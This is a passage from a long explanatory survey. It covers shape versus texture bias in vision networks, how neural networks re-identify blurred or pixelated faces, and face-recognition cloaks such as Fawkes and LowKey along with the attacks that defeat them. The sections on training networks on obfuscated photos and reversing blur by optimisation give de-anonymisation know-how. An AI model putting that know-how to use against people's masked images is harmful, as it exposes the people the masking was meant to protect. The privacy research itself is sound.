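The team also showed 51 people three textures at a time for 200 milliseconds and asked them to pick the one of a different type. All three transformers' scores correlated strongly with how well people could tell the types apart, but VGG-19's did not. This is weak evidence about architecture, because four types of texture make six pairs, so each correlation has only six data points. The study also tested only one convolutional network, and the models had learned different tasks. De Paolis and colleagues say that all four models trained on ImageNet, but CLIP learned from about 400 million captioned images. The transformers may be closer to people in this respect because of their training data.

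### Starting with poor eyesight

Babies first see a blurred, low-contrast and weakly coloured world, whereas networks are trained on sharp photographs from the start. Lu, Thorat and colleagues tested whether this matters in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025). They turned decades of measurements of human eyesight, covering birth to age 25, into a training schedule. In one version, each pass through the training pictures stood for two months of life.

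The schedule changes three things. It blurs the pictures less and less. In a picture 224 pixels wide, eyesight of 20/600 corresponds to a blur with a standard deviation of about 9 pixels, and normal 20/20 eyesight to about 0.3. It brings in colour gradually,

picture = (1 − S) × grey version + S × colour version,

where S rises from 0 for a newborn to 1 for an adult. Finally, it deletes each picture's weakest waves, those below a threshold that falls with age. The strongest waves mostly carry an object's broad structure, so the network sees that first and the fainter surface patterns later.

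With ordinary training on 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, a ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. A mild version of the training schedule raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. A stronger version raised shape bias to 0.83 but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy. The strongest reached 0.90, about the level of children aged four to six. In general, the settings that favoured shape most lost more accuracy, so the schedule did not reach human levels of shape bias without reducing accuracy.

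In this study contrast mattered more than blur, which most earlier work had credited. The contrast schedule alone raised shape bias to 0.73, compared with 0.41 for the blur schedule alone. The network chose shape less often when the team presented the same degrees of blur, contrast and colour in random order. This control separates the effect of developmental order from that of ordinary augmentation, which mixes clear and degraded pictures throughout training.

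Lu and colleagues also tested shapes hidden in scenes, such as an object's outline formed by parts of a landscape. Their most shape-biased network did best, but it named the hidden shape in only 36.2% of pictures, despite a near-human score on the cue-conflict images. An ordinary ResNet-50 named it in 8.7%, and one trained on stylised pictures in 14.3%. GPT-4o named it in 15.2% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21.2%, although the prompt told them to look for a shape. Both models are now several generations old.

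None of this proves that poor early eyesight gives people their preference for shape, though the idea fits evidence that children who have had surgery for cataracts present from birth can have lasting trouble with how parts are arranged. Comparisons between children and networks depend on the test. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) adapted the cue-conflict test to resemble the tests psychologists give children, and found that networks preferred shape.

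The training schedule also affects how well a network recognizes blurred images. As the blur on photographs of objects and faces increased, the accuracy of the network trained on this schedule declined roughly as people's did, while the ordinary network's fell sharply. Blur that prevents one ResNet-50 from recognizing a photograph may therefore not prevent another that was trained differently.

### More pictures, and pictures with text

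In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 models with 90 people on the 17 sets of altered pictures that Wolff and colleagues later used in their blurring experiment. More training data brought the largest improvements. Ordinary convolutional networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images were far more accurate on the altered pictures than those trained on ImageNet, and the best models matched or beat people on most of the sets. The people had only 200 milliseconds per picture and might have done better with more time.

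CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, was close to people on all the study's measures. To find out why, the team trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet labels generated by CLIP, but this didn't help. Training a ResNet-50 with CLIP's own method also gave poor results. CLIP's advantage seems to need both its training method and a transformer, so architecture can matter in combination with training even if it has little effect alone. Burgert and colleagues, who used cue suppression, also found that models trained on images with text came closest to people.

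Scale also helps with contour integration, the ability to join separate fragments of an outline into one object. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, drew objects from 12 categories as broken outlines, with between 12% and 100% of the fragments that would fit along the contour. They tested 50 people and 1,038 models. For people, accuracy followed

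accuracy ≈ 0.29 × ln(x) − 0.51,

where x is the percentage of fragments shown. With 35% of the fragments, the formula gives about 52%. The corresponding curve for models tested without any adjustment gives about 11%, where guessing would give 8%. Fitting a new final layer to each model raised this to about 35%, so part of the failure came from how the models turned their internal numbers into answers.

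Training set size correlated strongly with success (r = 0.81), accounting for about two thirds of the variation between models. Computation per image mattered less (r = 0.33), and architecture mattered little. The team trained 514 of the models itself to cover a wide range of dataset sizes, which makes the correlation more convincing than one from published models alone. Models approached human accuracy only when trained on about five billion images. GPT-4o was almost indistinguishable from people on this task, although it had missed most of the shapes hidden in scenes. Networks can also be trained directly on contour integration, and those that were had a higher shape bias than networks trained specifically for shape.

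In these experiments, changes in training have affected shape bias much more than changes in architecture. The same ResNet-50 design has had a shape bias of about 20%, 62%, 81% or 90%, depending on the training pictures and how researchers presented them. It is less clear which of these training methods, if any, resembles how people come to rely on shape. A person sees far fewer than five billion pictures in childhood, so the number of pictures can't fully explain why people rely on shape.

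### Asking a model to use a different cue

A user can ask a vision-language model to go by shape or by texture. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave the cue-conflict images to models from 2023 and early 2024. When the models chose from a list of categories, their shape bias was between 52.9% and 73.8%, well above an ordinary ResNet-50's 22% but well below people's 96%.

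The team then asked the models to identify either the shape or the texture, and used a language model to search for more effective wording. For one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, prompts could lower shape bias to 49% or raise it to 72% with little effect on accuracy. The search used the same images as the test, so the range may not hold exactly for other images. Models were easier to push towards texture than towards shape. Instructions also have a limited effect on people, who still had a shape bias of about 70% when told to ignore shape in the original experiment.

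The vision part of these models passes on information about both cues, but the language part's answer usually reflects only one. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most probable answers included both the shape and the texture for only 17.7% of images. So a confident answer based on one cue doesn't show that the model received no information about the other.

Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested newer open models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families on seven other conflicts, such as an object against a word printed over it. They also collected ten human answers per image from more than 54,000 people. On hybrid images, like the one of Einstein and Monroe, people named the coarse picture 79.5% of the time, while the four models that the team compared in detail did so 42% to 60% of the time. The human figure probably depends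 on how large the pictures appeared.

Prompts worked almost perfectly for some conflicts. Gemma 4 12B named the printed word in 6.6% of images by default and in 98.7% when asked to. For coarse against fine content, prompts moved the four models by only 7 to 15 percentage points. Several of the cues that prompts barely affected were hard to recover from the numbers that the vision part passes to the language part, so no wording could have made the model use them. Training a few extra inputs for the vision part, with the model's weights unchanged, raised the use of the chosen cue to between 87% and 99% for coarse against fine content and for foreground against background. A casual user can therefore direct such a model to the shop sign in the bakery picture by asking, but making it rely on the coarse forms requires access to the model's internals.

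### Failing on the same images

A model can come close to people's shape bias without processing images as they do. For example, adversarial training raises shape bias, but Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 that rotating images by 90 degrees cut adversarially trained networks' accuracy by 50%. Error consistency is a stricter test because it compares a model's answers with people's image by image.

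*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ, for two equally accurate observers, as the probability that one copies the other's answer rather than answering independently. This interpretation fails when their accuracies differ. Suppose a person is right on 50% of images and a model on 90%, and the model is right on every image that the person gets right. They agree on 60% of images and would agree on 50% by chance, so κ is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.2. No model with that accuracy could score higher against this person. Some of the low scores in earlier comparisons therefore reflect models that were more accurate than people.

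The measure is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval from 400 images was about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference between people and machines in the 2021 study. When they reanalysed the published data, the gap between people and machines remained, but many differences between models were not statistically significant. This is a reason for caution about small differences, such as the one between OpenCLIP's 0.35 with shrunken images and its 0.37 with blurred ones.

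Chang Ortega and colleagues also measured their networks' error consistency with people. Shape bias kept rising as they gave more weight to modelling whole photographs, but agreement with people on individual images was highest at an intermediate mixture. *LAION-C* (2025), a test with distortions chosen to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web-scale data, found κ between models and people of 0.15 to 0.45.

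How far the gap has closed depends on the type of picture. In the 2021 study, models trained on larger collections made mistakes more like people's on five of the 17 sets, which contained sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred pictures. On the other 12, which included low-contrast, noisy and false-colour pictures, the models were already more accurate than people, and further gains in accuracy did not make their mistakes more like people's. A model may therefore still recognise an object in a noisy or faded photograph when people no longer can.

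## Why blurred and pixelated images stay readable to machines

Newspapers, broadcasters and online maps usually hide a face by blurring or pixelating it. Both are forms of obfuscation, which means altering an image to hide information. They remove fine detail but keep the broad pattern of light and colour. Editors tend to check the result by eye, which isn't enough because machines and people rely on different information in an image.

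### Two kinds of averaging

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights follow a bell-shaped curve,

G(x, y) = (1 / 2πσ²) × exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²),

where x and y are the horizontal and vertical distances from the pixel and σ sets how far the blur spreads. Pixelation, also called mosaicing, divides the area into square blocks and gives every pixel the average value of its block:

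P(x, y) = (1/b²) × Σ I(b⌊x/b⌋ + i, b⌊y/b⌋ + j),

where I is the original image, b is the width of a block in pixels, ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and the sum runs over i and j from 0 to b − 1.

Unlike pixelation, blur can in principle be undone. A row of three pixels with values 40, 200 and 80 on a black background becomes 70, 130 and 90 after a blur with weights ¼, ½ and ¼. Anyone who knows the weights can recover the original values by solving three equations for three unknowns. Pixelating the row replaces each value with the average, about 107. This gives only one equation for three unknowns, which 100, 100 and 120 also satisfy.

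In practice, image files store whole numbers, and undoing a blur magnifies the rounding errors. In the three-pixel row, errors of up to half a unit can shift the recovered middle pixel by four units. A wide blur loses far more detail. The blur Wolff and colleagues used, for example, reduces the contrast of even bold stripes two pixels wide to less than one brightness step.

*How important are faces for person re-identification?* (2020) defends blurring, arguing that very strong blur permanently removes facial detail and badly damages recognition, and that Google has blurred faces in Street View since 2009 without any major deblurring incident. The lack of incidents is weak evidence, since someone who deblurs a face has little reason to announce it. A recognition system also doesn't need the lost detail if the coarse features that remain are enough to pick out the right person.

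### How few numbers identify a face

Suppose software pixelates a 96 by 96 pixel colour photograph of a face in blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. This makes 36 blocks with three colour values each, so 108 numbers replace the original 27,648. At 8 bits each, they take up 864 bits. Since n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities, telling 530 people apart takes log₂ 530, or about 9 bits, and telling apart everyone alive takes about 33.

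The picture holds at most 864 bits of information. The real amount is lower, because neighbouring blocks tend to have similar colours and most combinations of 108 numbers look nothing like a face. Much of the remaining information describes the lighting and the angle of the head. With fewer than 9 bits, no system could reliably tell all 530 people apart, though it could still narrow them down. The limit of 864 is far above that, so counting bits can't determine whether the face can be recognised.

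A network can use what remains because it adds up differences too small for a person to notice. Suppose the pixelated faces of two people differ by 5 brightness units on average in each of the 108 numbers, and each number varies across photographs of the same person with a standard deviation of 20. A guess between the two people based on a single number would be right 55% of the time. A guess based on all 108 would be right about 90% of the time if the variations were independent, but real blocks vary together, so the gain would be smaller. To learn how to weight each number, the network needs pixelated pictures of people whose names are known.

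### Training a network on altered pictures

*Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov, 2016) was the first broad demonstration that standard neural networks can learn to read blurred and pixelated images. The attacker in the paper knows how the pictures were altered and has clear, labelled photographs of everyone who might appear in them, as the operator of a social network would. The attacker alters these photographs in the same way, trains a network on them and uses it to identify the people in the protected pictures.

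The team used four collections: handwritten digits, small colour pictures of vehicles and animals (CIFAR-10), 400 photographs of 40 people (AT&T), and 66,033 photographs of 530 celebrities (FaceScrub). They trained a separate network for each collection and block size, and tested each one on pictures left out of its training.

| | Guessing | Unaltered | 2-pixel blocks | 4-pixel | 8-pixel | 16-pixel |
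|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10% | 98.7% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 83.4% | 52.1% |
| Vehicles and animals | 10% | 89.6% | 81.8% | 70.2% | 54.0% | 31.8% |
| 40 people | 2.5% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 96.3% | 95.0% | 96.3% |
| 530 celebrities | 0.19% | 75.5% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 65.3% | 57.6% |

The figures, from McPherson and colleagues, are the shares of test pictures the network labelled correctly. The same block size removes more detail from a smaller picture. The celebrity photographs were greyscale and 224 pixels wide, so 16-pixel blocks still left a 14-by-14 grid, or 196 numbers. The network kept about three quarters of its accuracy and did about 300 times better than guessing. The digits were only 32 pixels wide, so the same blocks left four grey squares, yet the network still labelled half of the digits correctly. In the row for 40 people, the apparent improvement with larger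 blocks is a difference of one photograph out of 80.

McPherson and colleagues also uploaded the 40 people's faces to YouTube as video and blurred them with the site's own tool. The team could not recognize any of the blurred faces by eye, but a network trained on other blurred frames identified 57.8% of them correctly.

"Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning" (2016) concluded that people may no longer be the "gold standard" for extracting information from images, and that designers should test protections against the best recognition algorithms. The advice is sound, although the researchers ran no formal experiment with people. Their test also favoured the networks, because every face belonged to someone they had been trained to recognise. A search among millions of faces, where the right person may be missing, is much harder. But the networks were simple even for 2016, so better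 ones might have recognised more.

An attacker can also restore the picture first, then run ordinary face recognition on the result. Ruchaud and Dugelay, in *Automatic Face Anonymization in Visual Data*, built software that detects a filter's type and strength, then picks a matching restoration method. It detected pixelation in 99.7% of cases and blur in 91.6%. When they supplied the filter's type and strength, restoration brought recognition rates close to those for clear faces. Their filters were fairly mild, though, with blocks of at most 10 pixels.

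*Fantômas* (Todt, Hanisch and Strufe, 2022) tested 15 methods of anonymising faces and found 11 at least partly reversible. The attacker doesn't need to know how a method works. They only need to put clear photographs through it, for example by uploading them to a site that masks faces automatically, and train a network on the pairs of clear and altered pictures.

Todt and colleagues distinguish two ways such a network can restore a face. Inversion undoes the operation, as in the three-pixel example. Reconstruction fills gaps using what the network has learned about faces in general, such as that the two eyes usually have the same colour. It can recover some hidden information, but it can also produce details that were never there. *A Step Forward Towards Trustworthy Risk-Aware Facial Retrieval (RA-FR)* (2026) describes a system that cleans up surveillance pictures before a face search by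 generating the missing fine detail, under constraints meant to preserve identity. Generated details such as eyelashes are plausible guesses, so a convincing restored face could lead a search to the wrong person.

### People recognise more than editors expect

Researchers have found that blur and pixelation often fail against people too. In *The impact of privacy protection filters on gender recognition* (Ruchaud, Antipov and colleagues, 2015), 2,652 online workers and a convolutional network trained only on unaltered pictures judged whether pedestrians in altered surveillance pictures were male or female. The network was about 10% better on pixelated pictures, and the two were close on blurred ones. People were about 15% better on darkened pictures, perhaps because some of them turned up their screen brightness. These results are weak evidence about whether the filters hide identity, because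 gender is a coarse property that shows in the whole figure, and the pixelation blocks were at most 7 pixels wide on bodies at least 120 pixels tall.

When people try to identify someone, their familiarity with that person matters most, as it did in the CCTV experiment that Menon and colleagues describe. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Pixelation and Blurring*, Lander, Bruce and Hill showed people television clips of celebrities whose faces were obscured. Viewers named 55% of the celebrities when the face was 10 blocks wide and 78% when it was 20 blocks wide. They did better with moving clips than with stills.

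Demanet, Dhont and colleagues (2007), in *Pixelating Familiar People in the Media*, tested how much hair and clothes help people recognise someone whose face is pixelated. They showed 37 volunteers photographs of 90 famous and 90 unknown people for three seconds each. The face was 8, 14 or 20 blocks wide from ear to ear, and the pixelation covered the face, the face and hair, or everything visible. With 20 blocks, the area covered made no difference. With 8, the volunteers recognised significantly fewer celebrities when the hair was also covered, and fewer still when the clothes were too. When only the face was covered, they named at least 45% of the celebrities they knew at every block size.

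Demanet and colleagues point out that journalists usually judge by eye whether a masked person is recognisable, although they seldom know the person. An editor looking at the woman outside the bakery sees her as the stranger does, but she may need protection from her friend, who would also recognise the scarf. In *Masking the identities of celebrities and personally familiar individuals* (2017), students identified pixelated celebrities and fellow students about equally well, and even the strongest of four levels of pixelation did not completely prevent recognition.

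The celebrity network in McPherson's experiment scored 57.6% on images 14 blocks wide. This is in the same range as these human results, but the tasks differ too much for a close comparison. The volunteers could see hair in many of the pictures and had to produce a name unaided, while the network chose from a list. The network was also trained on about 115 photographs of each celebrity, which made its familiarity with the faces closer to a friend's than a stranger's. A machine's main advantage over people here may be that it can become familiar with anyone whose labelled photographs are available.

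Ritchie, Kramer and colleagues (2016) found in *Enhancing CCTV* that pixelation made both people and face recognition software less accurate, and that averaging several pixelated pictures of the same person made both more accurate. The blocks probably fall on slightly different parts of the face in each picture, so the average contains detail that no single picture has. Video gives an attacker many pictures to average.

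People and machines don't always fail on the same masks, however. *Evaluating Automated Face Identity-Masking Methods* applied eight masks to videos of drivers whose faces volunteers had learned from photographs. The volunteers performed extremely poorly on six of the masks. A deep network's results only partly matched the volunteers' pattern.

### Reversing blur, and reading pixels without reversing them

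The most detailed recent comparison is *Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Meta. It compares blur, pixelation, pixelation with random noise added to each block, and cropping, which here means painting the area black. Adding the noise can provide a formal privacy guarantee. The researchers demonstrated one of their two attacks on blurred faces, but for ethical reasons they measured the attacks' success only on pictures of digits and licence plates.

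In their reversal attack, the attacker knows exactly which software produced the blurred picture y and with what settings p. The attack looks for a picture that gives the same result when it goes through the same software G:

x* = the x that makes ‖y − G(x, p)‖ smallest.

The attack starts from random noise, blurs it, compares the result with the blurred image y, and adjusts every pixel slightly to reduce the difference, repeating this up to 5,000 times. Standard software unintentionally makes this harder. PIL, a widely used image library, approximates Gaussian blur with three passes along the rows and three down the columns, rounding after each. Because of the rounding, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the attack can't determine which way to adjust it. The team rewrote the software so that the attack could treat each rounding step as if it passed changes through untouched.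 The rounded result still contained enough information for the attack to recover much of the original.

The attack can't work on pixelation because countless pictures produce the same pixelated result, including the protected picture itself, which doesn't change when pixelated again.

Their other attack, which they call discrimination, is to train a network on altered pictures with the right labels, as McPherson and colleagues did. In the table, "restored" means a network trained on clear pictures read the output of the reversal attack, and "retrained" means a network trained on altered pictures read altered pictures directly.

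| | Handwritten digits, restored | Handwritten digits, retrained | House numbers, restored | House numbers, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, small radius | 79.8% | 97.6% | 84.2% | 84.0% |
| Blur, large radius | 58.8% | 95.8% | 55.4% | 72.0% |
| Pixelation, 16 blocks | 23.4% | 83.5% | 25.9% | 55.1% |
| Pixelation, 4 blocks | 14.7% | 51.2% | 19.6% | 23.8% |
| Pixelation, 1 block | 5.6% | 22.1% | 19.6% | 19.6% |
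| 16 blocks with noise | 23.8% | 80.9% | 25.9% | 49.2% |
| 4 blocks with noise | 12.4% | 47.7% | 19.6% | 12.9% |

The figures are from Mahloujifar and colleagues, and the block counts are totals for the whole picture. On clear pictures, the readers scored 98.8% and 94.5%. Guessing gets about 10% on the handwritten digits and can reach nearly 20% on the house numbers, probably because some digits are much more common there than others.

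Blur hid the content least well in every comparison. A machine reader correctly identified 47.8% of the lightly blurred handwritten digits without restoration and 79.8% after the reversal attack. On licence plates, restoration raised the share of characters that a plate reader got right from 35% to 88% for the lighter blur and from 26% to 60% for the heavier one. Pixelation held that share to about 25%, close to the 22% that the reader scored when the whole plate was one colour. The plate comparison is uneven, though, because pixelation used only sixteen blocks to cover a whole row of characters, while the blur radius was at most a fortieth of the plate's diagonal.

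Pixelation can prevent an image from being restored and still leave it readable to a machine. When handwritten digits were pixelated with 16 blocks, attempts to restore them failed, but a retrained network read 83.5% of them. Mahloujifar and colleagues describe discrimination as a weaker attack than restoration because it only has to choose among known options, and as less realistic because it needs labelled examples altered in the same way. But someone with a list of suspects and their photographs can make such examples, and for faces, discrimination is often the attack to worry about.

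The retrained results are close to the earlier ones. McPherson and colleagues got 83.4% with 16 blocks and 52.1% with 4, while retraining gave 83.5% and 51.2%. The two teams worked nine years apart, so the limit probably comes from what the blocks contain, not from the network. The faint noise that Mahloujifar and colleagues added made little difference with 16 blocks.

They recommend pixelation "at the right level of granularity". Their results support this for house numbers at 4 blocks, but don't show how many blocks are safe for a face. Panek, Beliansky and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Structureless Visual Localization via Image Obfuscation*, treat both blur and pixelation as known not to protect privacy, on the grounds that software can recover the original image. That is too strong for pixelation, since software can only produce one of the many originals that fit the pixelated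 image. Their conclusion still seems right when an attacker has labelled photographs to train on.

Cropping leaves nothing of the face to attack, although a vision-language model can still interpret the hair, the clothes and the street. How much usefulness the picture loses depends on what it is for. Mahloujifar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the faces altered in each of the four ways. Accuracy was 75.9% with the faces intact, 75.0% with blur, 75.4% with each face replaced by its average colour, 75.3% with 16 noisy blocks and 75.1% with black squares. A model trained from scratch on 2.1 billion images with captions lost at most half a percentage point on ImageNet. The team ranks blur as the most useful method and cropping as the least, but blur had the lowest accuracy in both of these tests, and the differences are tiny.

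The ranking fits the results better when a model has to map out the parts of a body. One score for this task fell from 63.5 to 61.7 with blur, 61.2 with a single colour and 61.0 with black squares. So developers who release pictures for training lose little performance by blacking out the faces. News editors also care how the picture looks, which the team did not measure.

### Does texture explain it?

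Texture bias, the tendency of machines to rely on surface patterns that people ignore, does not explain these results well, because blur and pixelation destroy those patterns first. A BagNet that looks at patches 9 pixels wide would find mostly flat colour in a face with 16-pixel blocks. If machines depended only on fine texture, blur and pixelation would be good protections.

Networks trained only on clear photographs do struggle. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared people with three such networks on twelve kinds of altered picture, and people did much better on blurred ones. The team then trained new networks from scratch, each on one kind of altered picture. Each network beat people on the kind it had trained on but did very badly on others. A network trained on pictures with scattered black and white pixels did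 no better than guessing on another type of noise that looks much the same to people.

Retraining doesn't always put machines ahead of people. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017) found that people did better on blurred and noisy pictures even after the networks had been retrained on them. The networks were trained first on clear photographs and then on a mixture of clear and altered ones, which may explain the difference. A machine that does worse than people can still threaten privacy if it does usefully better than guessing.

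A network can therefore learn to recognise images from the coarse pattern of light and colour that survives blur, and it can sometimes do so from remnants of fine detail. McPherson and colleagues also attacked P3, a photo-sharing system that works in almost the opposite way from pixelation. JPEG describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels by its average and 63 waves of different fineness. P3 encrypts the average and the strongest waves, leaving only the weak ones in a public version where people can make out very little. Networks trained on these public versions identified the person in 97.5% of pictures from a set of 40 people and 40.0% from a set of 530 celebrities. At P3's most protective setting, they still identified 17.4% of the celebrity pictures, about 90 times the rate expected from guessing. P3 replaces each strong wave with a fixed value, so the networks may also have learned from where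 the strong waves had been.

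## Changing images so that machines fail and people notice nothing

A cloak is meant to do the reverse of a blur by leaving a face as recognisable to friends as before while causing a face recognition system to compute the wrong list of numbers from it. The woman outside the bakery can't cloak the passer-by's photograph, but she can cloak the photographs on her own profile, which a company might collect and use to identify her in the street. The two best-known tools, Fawkes and LowKey, both protect people in this indirect way.

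### How software computes a cloak

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, start with a face model Φ that turns a photograph x into a list of numbers, Φ(x). The software takes a photograph x_T of somebody else and searches for a small change δ to the first photograph that minimises

Dist(Φ(x_T), Φ(x ⊕ δ)) + λ × max(|δ| − ρ, 0),

where x ⊕ δ is the photograph with the change added. The first term is the distance between the other person's list and the list for the altered photograph, so reducing it makes the model measure the woman as if she were that other person. The second term is a penalty for visible changes. |δ| is a score for how visible the change is, ρ is the limit, and λ sets how much it costs to exceed the limit. With Fawkes's limit of 0.007, a change that scores 0.005 costs nothing, while one that scores 0.009 adds λ × 0.002. The search adjusts the pixels 1,000 times.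 The limit can be low because many tiny changes that push in the same direction add up.

The other person serves only as a target. The software could instead push the woman's list as far as possible from where it started, but aiming at a real face makes the search faster and avoids extreme lists that a company might spot. Fawkes draws candidates from a public collection of faces and picks the one least like the user according to the face model. Fawkes then makes a separate cloak for each photograph.

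### Fawkes and the wrong face

Fawkes targets companies that train a recogniser on labelled photographs of each person. Suppose the recogniser describes each face with only two numbers. A woman's real face is at (0, 0), her cloaked photographs are at (8, 6) and a stranger's photographs are at (3, 4). The recogniser trained on the cloaked photographs, so it has learned that the woman is at (8, 6). A passer-by's photograph of her has no cloak, so it lands near (0, 0). That is about 10 units from the woman's label and 5 from the stranger's, so the recogniser names the stranger.

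Fawkes protects a user only if someone else is a closer match for the recogniser. In one test, it protected the user 68% of the time when the recogniser could identify two people, and over 99% of the time when it could identify more than six. Shan and colleagues count any wrong name as a success, though it is not one for the stranger who is named.

When the user and the company used the same face model, the recogniser never identified the user correctly. When their models differed, the cloaks changed the lists much less. To fix this, the team computed cloaks on a face model that had gone through adversarial training, because changes that fool such a model tend to fool others as well. Protection then ranged from 95% to 100%.

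They also gave three commercial services 50 cloaked photographs of one team member, then tested the services with 32 ordinary photographs of the same person. Cloaks from an ordinary face model protected this person completely against Microsoft's service, 34% of the time against Amazon's and never against Face++, a Chinese service. Cloaks from the adversarially trained model protected them completely against all three. The test was small and covered only one person.

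Few people control every picture of themselves, and protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of a user's training photographs were uncloaked. The team therefore added a decoy account with pictures of another face, altered so that their lists resemble the user's real one. This gives the recogniser two names for the same face. It kept protection above 87% as long as less than 31% of the user's photographs were uncloaked. When the decoys had to work against four possible face models at once, average protection was lower, though still above 65%.

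### LowKey and the reference gallery

Large recognition systems usually don't train on each person they want to recognise. They compare the list for a new photograph, called the probe, with the lists for a gallery of labelled ones. Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, therefore alter the gallery photographs so that their lists lie far from those of the person's real face. Leaving out a scaling factor, LowKey looks for the altered photograph x′ that maximises

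(1/2n) × Σ [‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(x′))‖² + ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(G(x′)))‖²] − α × LPIPS(x, x′).

The formula measures only distance from the original, without a landmark. A finds the face and crops it to 112 by 112 pixels, so that the cloak still works after a real system prepares the photograph. The sum runs over n = 4 face models, f₁ to f₄, which makes the cloak less dependent on any one of them. G blurs the altered photograph, so the second distance counts only the part of the cloak that survives blurring. LPIPS estimates how different the two photographs look, and α sets its weight.

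Recognisers given blurred copies of protected photographs named the right person 13% to 23% of the time if the cloak had been computed without the blur term, and at most 1% of the time if it had been computed with it. Blurring easily removes fine patterns, so a durable cloak has to include coarser changes.

The main test used photographs of 530 celebrities, 100 of whom were protected. The test of Amazon's service also used about a million photographs of other people.

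| | Microsoft, closest match | Amazon, closest match | Amazon, 50 closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cloak | 90.5% | 93.7% | 95.4% |
| Fawkes | 74.2% | 77.5% | 94.9% |
| LowKey | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| No cloak, large photographs | 86.0% | 89.0% | 98.5% |
| LowKey, large photographs | 0.0% | 11.0% | 32.5% |

The figures, from Cherepanova and colleagues, are the shares of probe photos that the service matched to the right person. The last column applies when police look through a list of candidates. Fawkes did far worse here than in its own paper, although the team used Fawkes's strongest setting. The bigger gallery may explain part of the difference.

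LowKey was weaker on large photographs, the kind people post, though that test covered only ten people. Amazon's service still had the right person among its 50 closest matches for 32.5% of the photographs it was asked to identify. This fell to 19% when those photographs were small, like those from a security camera, and to 11% when each person had only five photographs in the gallery, so posting fewer pictures makes LowKey more effective.

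### How much people notice

Both tools limit visible changes with a formula that estimates how different two images look to a person. Fawkes uses DSSIM, which compares the local structure of the images, and LowKey uses LPIPS, which compares the internal values that a network trained on ImageNet computes for each image. The Fawkes paper calls a cloak at the DSSIM limit barely detectable. At the strongest setting, however, Cherepanova and colleagues found that Fawkes left marks resembling moustaches or lines on the nose, while LowKey changed the texture of the skin and added spots. When they made LowKey's changes fainter by raising α from 0.05 to 0.08, the share of people Amazon's system found within its 50 closest matches rose from 2.4% to 17.2%.

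A team at the National University of Singapore measured how sensitive people are to image distortion. According to Help Net Security's *New technique keeps your online photos safe from facial recognition algorithms*, 234 participants looked at pairs of copies drawn from a set of 860 images and picked the distorted copy in each pair. Their sensitivity depended on lighting, texture, and the meaning and emotional tone of the objects. The team used the answers to map where people notice distortion least and put the changes there. The paper is *Human-imperceptible Privacy Protection Against Machines*, by Shen and others (2019), according to Asian Scientist's *Hiding Images From Prying AIs* (2020).

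In the bakery photograph, such a method would probably change the brick wall or the ribbed scarf rather than a smooth cheek. That works for hiding objects or scenes, but a cloak against face recognition has to change the face itself, because the system crops the face and discards the rest. But comparing two copies side by side is a strict test of whether people notice the changes, since someone scrolling past a profile picture never sees the original. A friend might still wonder about the spots.

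### A posted photograph stays the same while recognisers improve

The most serious objection comes from Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. They tested both tools on celebrity photographs, with 20 people taking turns as the protected user. The cloaks worked at first. A standard recogniser misidentified 8% of ordinary photographs of unprotected people and 55% to 77% of ordinary photographs of people who had cloaked their online pictures.

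Fawkes and LowKey are publicly available, including to the companies they are meant to defeat. Researchers used the tools to cloak photographs of people whose names they knew, then trained a recogniser on the clean and cloaked versions together. It recognised cloak users as reliably as everyone else. A separate detector identified cloaked photographs with 99.8% precision and recall, so using a cloak could itself attract attention.

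A company can also defeat cloaks without knowing that they exist, by switching to a newer face model.

| | Model that the first Fawkes targeted | Model that the updated Fawkes targeted | MagFace | Fine-tuned CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes, July 2020 | fooled | not fooled | not fooled | not fooled |
| Fawkes, April 2021 | fooled | fooled | not fooled | not fooled |
| LowKey, January 2021 | fooled | fooled | fooled | not fooled |

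The table summarises results from Radiya-Dixit and colleagues. MagFace, a face recognition model, appeared eight months after the first version of Fawkes. CLIP, the model trained on captioned images, came out in the same month as LowKey. The researchers adapted CLIP to faces themselves and knew of no recognition system built on it, so the CLIP column shows only what a company could have done.

CLIP is also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, so somebody could design a cloak that fools it, but the new cloak wouldn't protect photographs that companies had already collected. Users have to choose a cloak before posting, and a company can run newer models on the same photographs years later. If a cloak had a 90% chance of fooling each new recogniser, independently of the others, the chance of fooling ten in a row would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The company needs only one recogniser to succeed,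 and it can wait for it, because a model that has learned a face at 20 can still recognise it at 30.

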